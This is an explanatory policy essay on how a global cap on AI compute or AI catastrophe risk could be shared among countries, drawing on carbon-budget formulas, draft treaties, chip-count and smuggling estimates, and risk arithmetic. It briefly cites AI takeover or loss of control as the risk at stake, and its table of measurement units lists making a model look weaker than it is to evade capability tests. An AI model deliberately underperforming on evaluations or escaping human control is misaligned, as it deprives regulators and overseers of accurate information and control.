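# Dividing a global limit on AI compute or AI risk fairly among countries

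## Carbon budgets and the AI limits now proposed

A global limit on artificial intelligence (AI) would cap either the computing power the world uses for AI or the total danger that AI systems are allowed to create. No such limit exists, but if governments agreed on one, they would have to decide how much of it each country may use. Climate negotiators have faced a similar question since 1991, when talks began on a United Nations climate convention, and the debate since then has produced several formulas for sharing a fixed amount of carbon dioxide between rich and poor countries. Applying those formulas to AI requires some arithmetic and a few terms from both fields.

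### The carbon budget

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries. The warming it causes therefore depends on the total emitted since industrialisation began, and hardly at all on where or in which year a given tonne went up. The relation is close to a straight line. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, put the slope at about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A temperature goal then fixes a quantity:

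remaining budget = (temperature goal − warming so far − warming expected from other gases) ÷ warming per tonne

The world had already warmed by about 1.07 °C in the 2010s, and methane and other gases would add roughly 0.2 °C more. If the goal is 1.5 °C, that leaves about 0.23 °C for carbon dioxide. By the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne, this gives a carbon budget of some 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. At around 40 billion tonnes a year, the world would use it up in a little over twelve years.

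A carbon budget raises a question of fairness because all countries share it, so a country that cuts its emissions late leaves less for those that have barely begun to industrialise. China emits about 12 billion tonnes a year, which comes out of the same 500 billion tonnes that Canada and Chad draw on. The size of the budget also depends on how much risk governments accept. A budget of 500 billion tonnes gives the world an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. For a two-in-three chance, governments would have only 400 billion tonnes to share, and for a five-in-six chance, 300 billion.

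One of three relevant schemes for dividing a carbon budget is equal per-capita shares. It would give each country an allowance, the part of the budget it may use, in proportion to its population. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi made an influential case for this scheme in 1991.

Under contraction and convergence, the global total would shrink each year while national shares moved from present use to equal shares per person by a set date. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute in London developed the idea during the 1990s.

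Greenhouse Development Rights (GDRs) would divide the burden of cutting emissions according to wealth and past emissions, and would exempt people below an income threshold. Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and colleagues set out the scheme in 2007.

### Compute, training and inference

The nearest AI equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. It is the usual unit for counting compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes compute as a critical input to both. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* covers models that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, which corresponds to a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry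 uses as a yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them would need a little more than a day at full speed to reach 10²³ FLOP, and in practice two or three times as long.

Training, or a training run, is the process that produces a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it tasks such as solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant. Inference is running the finished model for users. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most proposals for limits are about frontier models because their makers understand them least.

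Statistics on national compute mostly count chips, or chips converted into "H100-equivalents", which measures capacity. FLOP measure how much computation someone did with that capacity. A carbon budget is more like a count of FLOP, because it counts the tonnes a power station emits rather than the station's size.

### Who wants a limit, and whether anyone would divide it

Some researchers have drafted whole treaties. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published one based on a limit on the size of any single training run. The limit would be the same for every country.

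Since the summer of 2026, people at the companies that build frontier models have joined in. In July, more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed a statement (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide slowdown, on the same day that his company reported how much work its AI agents now do (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

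Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the same month. His main worry is that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and that this loop could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, the embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI, and pacing.

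On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed for OpenAI with *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as safety measures earn more confidence and as human abilities grow. The education researcher Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), reads the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits at all. That is probably too harsh, since OpenAI's leaders also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. But his objection matters for allocation, because a limit that rises with confidence differs from a carbon budget, which the temperature goal fixes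 regardless of confidence.

Neither Amodei's three steps and five elements nor OpenAI's principles include a rule for dividing a total among countries. Pachocki has since suggested that each company adopt "common limits", partly based on how well its models predict text, and hold at each one until its ability to understand and monitor AI has caught up. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his own company's figures in reply. These limits would be the same for everyone, like a speed limit on a road, so there would be no total to divide. The ceiling on training runs in the 2025 draft treaty is the same kind of limit.

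*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes closest to proposing a division, though it divides each company's compute by purpose rather than a global total among countries. Each company would log all its compute, sort it by purpose, publish the result and let an outside auditor check it. Pacing then means moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, that research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent.

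Still, a plan can settle national shares without mentioning them. Suppose every company had to limit capability research to 20 percent of its own compute. A company with ten times its rival's chips could still use ten times as much compute for that research, and the country with the most chips would keep its lead. Climate negotiators call this grandfathering, where past use sets future entitlements, and it is the default when nobody chooses another rule. Amodei makes one proposal that directly affects national shares, which is for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls, the US rules that keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers. Those controls already distribute compute between countries, though not by any formula that the recipients have agreed to.

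### Where the compute is now

Grandfathering would lock in present holdings, which are extremely lopsided. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, has built the most direct estimate of them from customs records and figures on domestic chip production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Customs records work well for this purpose because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report from Taipei). The gap is growing, and the American share of new compute was 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

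The figure for China is the less certain of the two. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, which falls to 10 percent after adjusting for performance because China relies more on weaker chips. An older Epoch AI estimate, from May 2025, covers clusters of AI chips and puts China's share of their total performance at 15 percent and the US share at about three-quarters. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median of 660,000 is roughly a third of all the compute in the country, which implies a Chinese total of about two million H100-equivalents.

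The world total at around that time was 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which would put China's share near 12 percent. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, the share would be about a sixth. Ten percent is therefore a reasonable working figure, though possibly a low one. The uncertainty is too small to put the American lead in doubt. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

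All these numbers are based on where the chips are, which is only one way to assign compute to a country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they build abroad as well as at home. If an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia for customers in Indonesia, the compute could be assigned to any of the three countries. Climate accountants have a similar dispute over whether to assign a steel mill's emissions to the country where the mill is or the country that buys the steel. They mostly settled on the country where the mill is. Location is the natural first choice for AI too, if only because a government can inspect what is on its own territory.

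That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, which differ so much that an average would overstate the share of those at the bottom. Epoch AI observes that even Germany, Japan and France, which have a long record in supercomputing, play only marginal roles in large AI clusters. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. The poorest countries often lack the basic infrastructure a data centre needs. Close to 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa live without electricity, according to the World Bank.

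### The 100-unit example

The climate formulas are easier to compare when applied to the same numbers. Suppose the world now uses 100 units of AI compute, split among countries according to Epoch AI's estimate. The population shares match the UN's World Population Prospects, which for 2025 gives 347 million people in the United States and 1,416 million in China, out of 8.23 billion worldwide. Suppose also that governments have agreed on a compute budget of 50 units, which limits the total compute used worldwide in a period. No such budget exists, so every figure below is illustrative.

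| | Present use (units) | Share of world population | Units per 1 percent of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4.2% | 17.1 |
| China | 10 | 17.2% | 0.6 |
| Rest of the world | 18 | 78.6% | 0.2 |
| World | 100 | 100% | 1.0 |
| *Illustrative cap* | *50* | | |

The last column shows that, per person, the United States has about 30 times as much AI compute as China and about 75 times as much as the rest of the world, which makes any appeal to equality difficult. The cap is also smaller than what the United States uses by itself, so American users would have to give up 22 of their 72 units even if every other country switched off all its AI chips. If every country instead cut its use by half, which is grandfathering again, the United States would keep 36 units, China 5 and the rest of the world 9.

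The example uses all AI compute as a stand-in for training compute, although the proposed limits are mostly on training and many chips do other work. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier companies. A count of frontier training alone would be even more unequal. In Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's database of notable models by country, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. Counting only frontier training would therefore shrink the rest of the world's 18 units to almost nothing, and any scheme that bases allocations on present use would have almost no use to count in about 190 countries.

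The cap of 50 is also arbitrary, more so than any figure in climate policy. The carbon budget of 500 billion tonnes follows from a temperature goal and the measured warming per tonne emitted. Nobody has established how much each additional FLOP raises the probability of a catastrophe, so a compute limit can't be derived from a safety goal in the same way. Half is a convenient choice under which somebody has to give something up. The cut is milder than it sounds, because global capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Stanford HAI's figures. If use has kept pace with capacity, a cap at half of today's level would return the world to its compute use of about seven months ago.

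## Deciding whether the limit covers single training runs, total compute or total risk

The cap of 50 units in the example is a compute budget. Governments could instead set a run ceiling, which limits the size of any single training run and is the same for everyone, or a risk budget, which limits the total probability of catastrophe that all AI developers together may create in a period. They would have to choose the type of limit before negotiating shares, because a run ceiling sets no total to divide.

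### A run ceiling

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an early draft treaty of this kind in 2023. It would have banned AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those trained with more than 10²¹. Governments would have reviewed the upper limit at least once a year, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. An international agency could have lifted the ban once it had compelling evidence that AI at or above human level was safe to build.

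*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) sets the ban at the same 10²⁴ FLOP and gives much more detail on smaller runs. Developers need no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s would reach in about a week. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand to an international technical body and give the body's staff access to its code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities.

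Models trained before the agreement would stay in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of them had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers could keep adjusting these models, using at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

Nothing in such a treaty needs dividing, because one country's training run does not use up another's permission. Equal permission can still go with very unequal use. A thousand H100s need about twelve days at full speed, and in practice perhaps a month, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the United States has 72 percent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents and China has 10 percent, American developers could carry out about 12,000 such runs at once and Chinese developers about 1,700. A country with a single cluster of a thousand chips could carry out one. (These figures are illustrations, since many of the chips do other work.)

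The ceiling is also harder on latecomers than on leaders, because countries keep the large models their companies trained before the agreement, and a country without one may not train its first. Many large models are free for anyone to download, which reduces this disadvantage. But the draft also gives the United States and China more power than other countries, since they are the only initial members of its governing council and each holds a veto. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector. If Brazil stayed out of the agreement, the members would deny it AI chips.

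Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Leaders would have to stop at the ceiling, and everyone else could catch up to it. Whether that erodes the lead depends on the treaty's separate ban on research into better algorithms. The compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present-day model trained with a hundred times as much compute. An effective ban would stop this, and models already trained above the ceiling would stay ahead for as long as it lasted. The ban has a good safety rationale, since without it the ceiling would soon permit dangerous models, but it would also preserve the lead.

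Friedman's point about another slowdown plan, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, also applies here. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing, and Washington would probably not accept one that let Chinese companies catch up.

### Who gains when the ceiling rises

In both drafts, the limit is expected to loosen or end at some point. When it does, everyone again gets the same permission, and the countries with the most chips benefit most. If the limit rose from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a cluster of 100,000 H100s at full speed could complete a run of the new size in about four months, while 1,000 H100s would need 32 years.

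Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the conditions under which governments might relax a run ceiling. None of the arms control and environmental treaties the paper surveys specify what would count as success and so end the treaty. Finke grades seven types of condition on criteria including accuracy, meaning how well each one tracks whether the danger has really fallen. The table gives those grades, and its last column draws partly on the paper's remarks and partly on who would hold the chips, models and votes.

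| Exit condition | Accuracy, according to Finke | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| None, so that ending the treaty takes everyone's consent | Medium | Owners of the best existing models, whose government can veto any change |
| A fixed end date | Low | Countries with the most chips, whose developers can prepare for the day |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Countries that can rebuild a frontier programme by themselves |
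| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Countries whose experts judge the progress |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Anyone who wants to keep the limit and is prepared to stage an incident |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Any country whose membership is a requirement, since it can hold out |
| Conditions that the parties agree later | Not graded | Countries with a say when the time comes |

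A fixed date has another drawback. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, warns that an international slowdown could leave a lot of compute outside capability research. Developers could then turn all of it to that research at once when the agreement dissolved. On present figures, most of that compute would be in American hands.

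The right to withdraw is also more useful to some countries than to others. Finke recommends four months' notice because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This gives a large signatory time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. A small signatory would gain little from withdrawing, because it would have no frontier programme to return to and, under the terms Scher and colleagues propose, would lose its supply of chips.

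Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Extension requires agreement, so a country that expected to win an unrestricted race could reject every proposal and wait for the treaty to end. The paper assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, which gives Washington the strongest temptation to do so. If the limit instead stayed in place until the parties agreed to change it, the advantage would move to countries content with the status quo. A government that cares about fairness should therefore consider what happens if talks fail as closely as it considers the limit itself.

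### A compute budget

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set both a ceiling and a budget. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons for any of the five signatories. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of each country's battle fleet, so the negotiators had to agree on a ratio. The United States and the British Empire each got 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio roughly followed the size of existing fleets, an approach called grandfathering. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, after the other powers had refused it equality.

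A compute budget is like the total tonnage. If the world may use 50 units and the United States takes 36, only 14 remain for everyone else. A budget also affects safety differently from a ceiling on single runs, because it slows the whole field but sets no separate limit on the largest run. In the example, the United States could put all 36 units into one training run, which a ceiling would forbid. Governments might well want both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines ceilings on runs with limits on chip production and quotas for compute use, and the quotas would need some rule for sharing.

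In January 2025 the Biden administration set country-by-country caps on compute exports to most of the world, a step that CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls unprecedented. The basic quota was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, the same for India as for Luxembourg. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before companies had to comply. The United States set the quotas as limits on its own exports, without negotiating them with the recipients. Even so, the rule shows how quickly a government that limits total compute needs a way to allocate it, even a crude one.

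A plan can also set a worldwide budget and leave its division among countries open. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), describes the plan's worldwide caps on inference, which vary with how much privacy users get. The largest is 100 billion H100-equivalents, for inference whose operators don't guarantee that they delete users' prompts. The caps sort compute by type of use, and disputes between countries about what to prohibit are decided by "bargaining clout". The critic objects that governments sign agreements to escape such bargaining, and would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without a procedure for settling disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose structure would improve on the present situation, and invited better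 ideas. That is a reasonable defence of a first draft, but a treaty would need a way to settle these disputes.

### The arithmetic of a risk budget

Governments could limit risk directly, since compute matters to safety only because it can produce dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if governments could do it competently. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the risk each company poses over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay under a limit, such as a 1 percent chance per month of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

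A limit per company is not yet a budget for the world. To get from one to the other, call the probability that developer *i* causes a catastrophe in a given year r_i, and assume for now that the developers' risks are independent. The chance that developer *i* causes no catastrophe is 1 − r_i. Multiplying these chances for all developers gives the probability of a year without catastrophe, so

total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − r_i)

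where ∏ means the product over all developers. With twenty developers at 0.1 percent a year each, the total is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent. For risks this small, simple addition gives nearly the same answer.

Adding risks together overstates the total when the risks are large. For three companies that each have a 1 percent risk a month for eighteen months, addition gives 54 percent but the formula gives 42 percent, because addition repeatedly counts the cases in which more than one company fails. The 42 percent figure is close to the 40 percent in the AI Futures Project's example, which assumes three frontier companies. In that example, the risk from a full-speed race is 75 percent.

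Risks from independent developers, even large ones, add exactly when measured as cumulative hazard, which is −ln(1 − r) for a probability r. Gan (2026) uses this measure in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. An allocator could divide a total hazard by any formula and convert the shares back into probabilities. Suppose governments accepted a total risk of 1 percent a year. If shares were proportional to population, the United States could create a risk of about 0.04 percent, China 0.17 percent and the rest of the world 0.79 percent. If shares were proportional to present compute use, the figures would be about 0.72, 0.10 and 0.18 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since no such budget exists.

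### Whether anyone can have a fair share of risk

The argument for equal shares of the atmosphere has a physical basis. Oceans and forests absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and Agarwal and Narain argued in 1991 that this capacity belongs equally to everyone. Nobody has found anything that absorbs catastrophic risk in the same way, or shown that any amount of that risk is harmless.

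The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because both budgets are amounts of harm that governments would decide to accept. A carbon budget of 500 billion tonnes gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, and even that much warming does damage. The main difficulty for AI is that the proposed risk is far higher than regulators accept elsewhere. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) cites the American aviation regulator, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the event would be much worse.

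*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave five of these risks a more than 10 percent probability of causing a catastrophe, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10 percent probability over five years as intolerable. If the experts are roughly right, total risk would already exceed a tolerable limit, and countries would have only reductions to divide.

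Fairness also depends on who bears the risk. AI development, like emitting carbon dioxide, can harm people who took no part in it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that nobody may expose another person to risk unless the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff explain in a 2012 survey of the philosophical literature that some such exception is hard to avoid, because an absolute right against risks from other people would rule out driving and much of ordinary life.

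Driving can meet Hansson's condition because most people create the risk, bear it and benefit from the roads. Frontier AI doesn't obviously meet it. People in Chad bear the risk of a catastrophe that begins in a Californian data centre, but they get little of the profit and have little say in the decisions. Letting them create some risk of their own wouldn't reduce the risk they already bear, and if they did so, everyone would be in more danger. Giving them a share of the benefits and a say over the total risk would come much closer to meeting Hansson's condition.

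Developers' incentives make the mismatch worse. In Gan's model, each of three racing companies keeps the full advantage of moving faster but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. The model assumes that the race has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff lowers the risk to about 6 percent. If one company alone adopts the slower pace, the risk falls only to 57 percent. The model is stylised, but it supports a limit that binds every company.

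A risk budget also needs values for r_i that rival governments accept. Statisticians can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, but they have no comparable way to estimate the risk that a developer creates. Gan compares the 75 percent with a forecasting group's 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and with medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These figures differ partly because the questions were somewhat different. Estimates also depend on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert attributes 67 percent of global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 percent if it is slow.

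Under a risk budget, every disagreement about how much risk a developer poses becomes a dispute over allowances. If a Chinese developer's limit were 0.1 percent, Chinese assessors might estimate its risk at 0.05 percent and American assessors at 0.5 percent, and neither side could prove the other wrong. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would put pressure on assessors, that a government could use the assessments against companies it disliked, and that the United States and China would find it hard to agree on auditors.

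Even with perfect estimates of each developer's risk, the total depends on whether their failures are correlated. If all twenty developers rely on the same safety method, and it has a 0.1 percent chance of failing for all of them together, the total risk is 0.1 percent and removing nineteen of them would change nothing. If their failures are independent, the total is about 2 percent and each developer adds almost its full 0.1 percent. A developer's contribution therefore depends on what the others do. Different kinds of catastrophe can also depend on one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that several independent dangers raise the total, but notes that some may move in opposite directions. For instance, evidence that AI is unlikely to take over by itself could make catastrophic misuse by people more likely.

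When causes interact, there is no single correct way to split the result among them. In Gan's model, which splits risk between motives rather than developers, companies race partly because they compete for a commercial prize and partly because each ignores most of the shared danger. Removing the competition first eliminates 91 percent of the excess risk, but removing it second eliminates only 39 percent. The same difficulty arises within a single AI system. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides a system's risk among data, hardware and models to set a budget for each, but warns that the division is a working convention, not a claim that the three are causally independent.

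The choice of baseline can make a developer's contribution to total risk look negligible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that many developers now measure marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk compared with a baseline, and that they use different baselines. A developer that uses its rivals' models as the baseline can report that its own model adds almost no risk. Twenty developers could all report this truthfully while the total risk stayed high.

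Governments still can't avoid the question. If they allow any frontier development, they accept whatever total risk comes with it, and some countries will create more of that risk than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar point about a company whose framework leaves its risk tolerance vague. The company still operates with a tolerance, which is implicit in each of its capability thresholds. In the AI Futures Project's example, three American companies create a 40 percent risk for the whole world. This amounts to giving the United States the entire risk allowance, although nobody had to write down or defend that allocation.

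This is a good reason for governments to state the total risk they accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises them to leave a margin of safety and to settle such thresholds in talks with many stakeholders, which could give the people who bear the risk some say. It is a much weaker reason to divide that total into national entitlements. Governments also accept some risk from laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, but nobody proposes giving each country an equal quota of leaks. Risk estimates are more useful earlier, for deciding how high to set a ceiling on training runs or how large to make a compute budget. Countries would then divide compute, which inspectors can at least try to count.

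## Choosing between operations, chips, effective compute and measured capability as the unit

Governments would need a unit to divide a compute budget. Climate negotiators had an easy choice, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does almost the same harm wherever and whenever someone emits it. Winds mix the gas through the atmosphere within a year or two, so a tonne from Shanghai warms the planet as much as a tonne from Toronto. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already in the air absorbs much of the same radiation. But the oceans also take up a smaller share of each extra tonne, and the two effects roughly cancel.

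The danger of a FLOP varies widely with the algorithm, and algorithms differ between companies and improve every month. It also depends on what the compute is used for. A large weather model adds nothing to the risk of losing control of AI, while *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warns that some specialised models could be dangerous despite using little compute. The danger also depends on how much compute goes into a single training run, because a thousand runs of 10²³ FLOP don't produce the model that one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would.

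An allocator could count operations (FLOP) or the chips that perform them. It could also use effective compute, which multiplies compute by the gain from better algorithms, or the measured capability of the finished model.

| Unit | Who can verify it | How to evade it | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Inspectors with access to a data centre's logs | Hidden clusters, or training disguised as other work | Countries with the best algorithms |
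| Chips | Chip factories and customs offices | Smuggling, or renting chips abroad | Countries with the best chips |
| Effective compute | Auditors who can read the training code | Hiding algorithmic gains | Countries with older algorithms |
| Measured capability | Testers with access to unreleased models | Making a model look weaker than it is | Countries still below the limit |

### Operations

A developer can calculate the FLOP of a pretraining run before it starts. For most language models, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of words it learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP.

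Even a treaty that counts operations would have to specify which kind, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. On older chips, 8-bit arithmetic is usually twice as fast as 16-bit. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Sastry and colleagues consider computing power easy to measure, report and verify. That is true for a developer who wants to report honestly, but a rival government's inspectors would need to tell training from inference without seeing the company's secrets. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that if nobody trusted the monitoring, governments might have to switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Developers could also spread a training run across many sites, each too small to attract inspectors. Barnett suggests limiting the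 memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for the data traffic such a run creates.

If a limit covers only some uses of compute, developers will also relabel their work as exempt. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower rule that leaves companies compute for safety research, but would still rather count too much than too little.

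The bigger problem is that a FLOP buys more each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that continues, the value of a fixed allowance after *t* years, measured in today's FLOP, is

value = allowance × 6ᵗ

After two years, 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP now. Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s at full speed would take more than three years to train a model that capable today, but about a month two years from now.

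In the 100-unit example, the cap of 50 units would be worth 1,800 of today's units after two years. Better algorithms would offset the initial halving in less than five months. A cap in FLOP therefore has to keep shrinking to hold capability steady.

How fast the allowance must shrink depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers dispute. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over two years, threefold annual progress would multiply the effective compute from a fixed allowance by 9, and sixtyfold progress would multiply it by 3,600. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs don't get much bigger (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report).

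### Chips

Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects and very few factories make the advanced ones. An inspector can check a delivery without learning anything about the buyer's algorithms. Barnett expects new production to be considerably easier for governments to track than chips already sold.

A simple count of chips would be very crude, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, and cautions that memory and the connections between chips matter as well.

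The Biden administration's short-lived export quotas used a similar unit, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the quota of about 50,000 H100s per country came to 790 million of these units. Chips below a certain performance, such as Nvidia's H20, didn't count towards the quota. Such exemptions can leave out a lot of compute. China, which was outside the quota system, bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, more than four times the quota, before the United States restricted them in April 2025.

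Smuggling shows how large the errors in a chip count can be. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled. As its *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains, smugglers have to divert chips from legal supply chains and then sell them, so the researchers estimated the total once from diversions and once from sales.

To estimate diversion, they collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of this total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The researchers then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming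 that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The resale estimate is the number of dealers in China's grey market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) multiplied by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), plus an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. Its median is about 700,000. A simulation combined this estimate with the one for diversion, which was given more weight, and produced the overall median of 660,000.

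The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses about what went undetected, and the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Trade statistics at least show a gap in the records. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

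The width of the range is the main problem for an allocator. The gap between the low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 26 of the Biden-era quotas. Even at the low estimate of 290,000, the chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days at full speed if someone gathered them in one place. A global cap would give more governments a reason to hide chips, and Barnett warns that some might stockpile them before the cap took effect.

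Chip counts also miss rented compute. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers, which US rules generally allowed when the estimate was published.

### Effective compute

An allocator could correct for better algorithms by multiplying FLOP by the efficiency gained since a base year. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years after the base year would count as 3.6 × 10²⁷. The cap could stay the same because the count would already include algorithmic progress.

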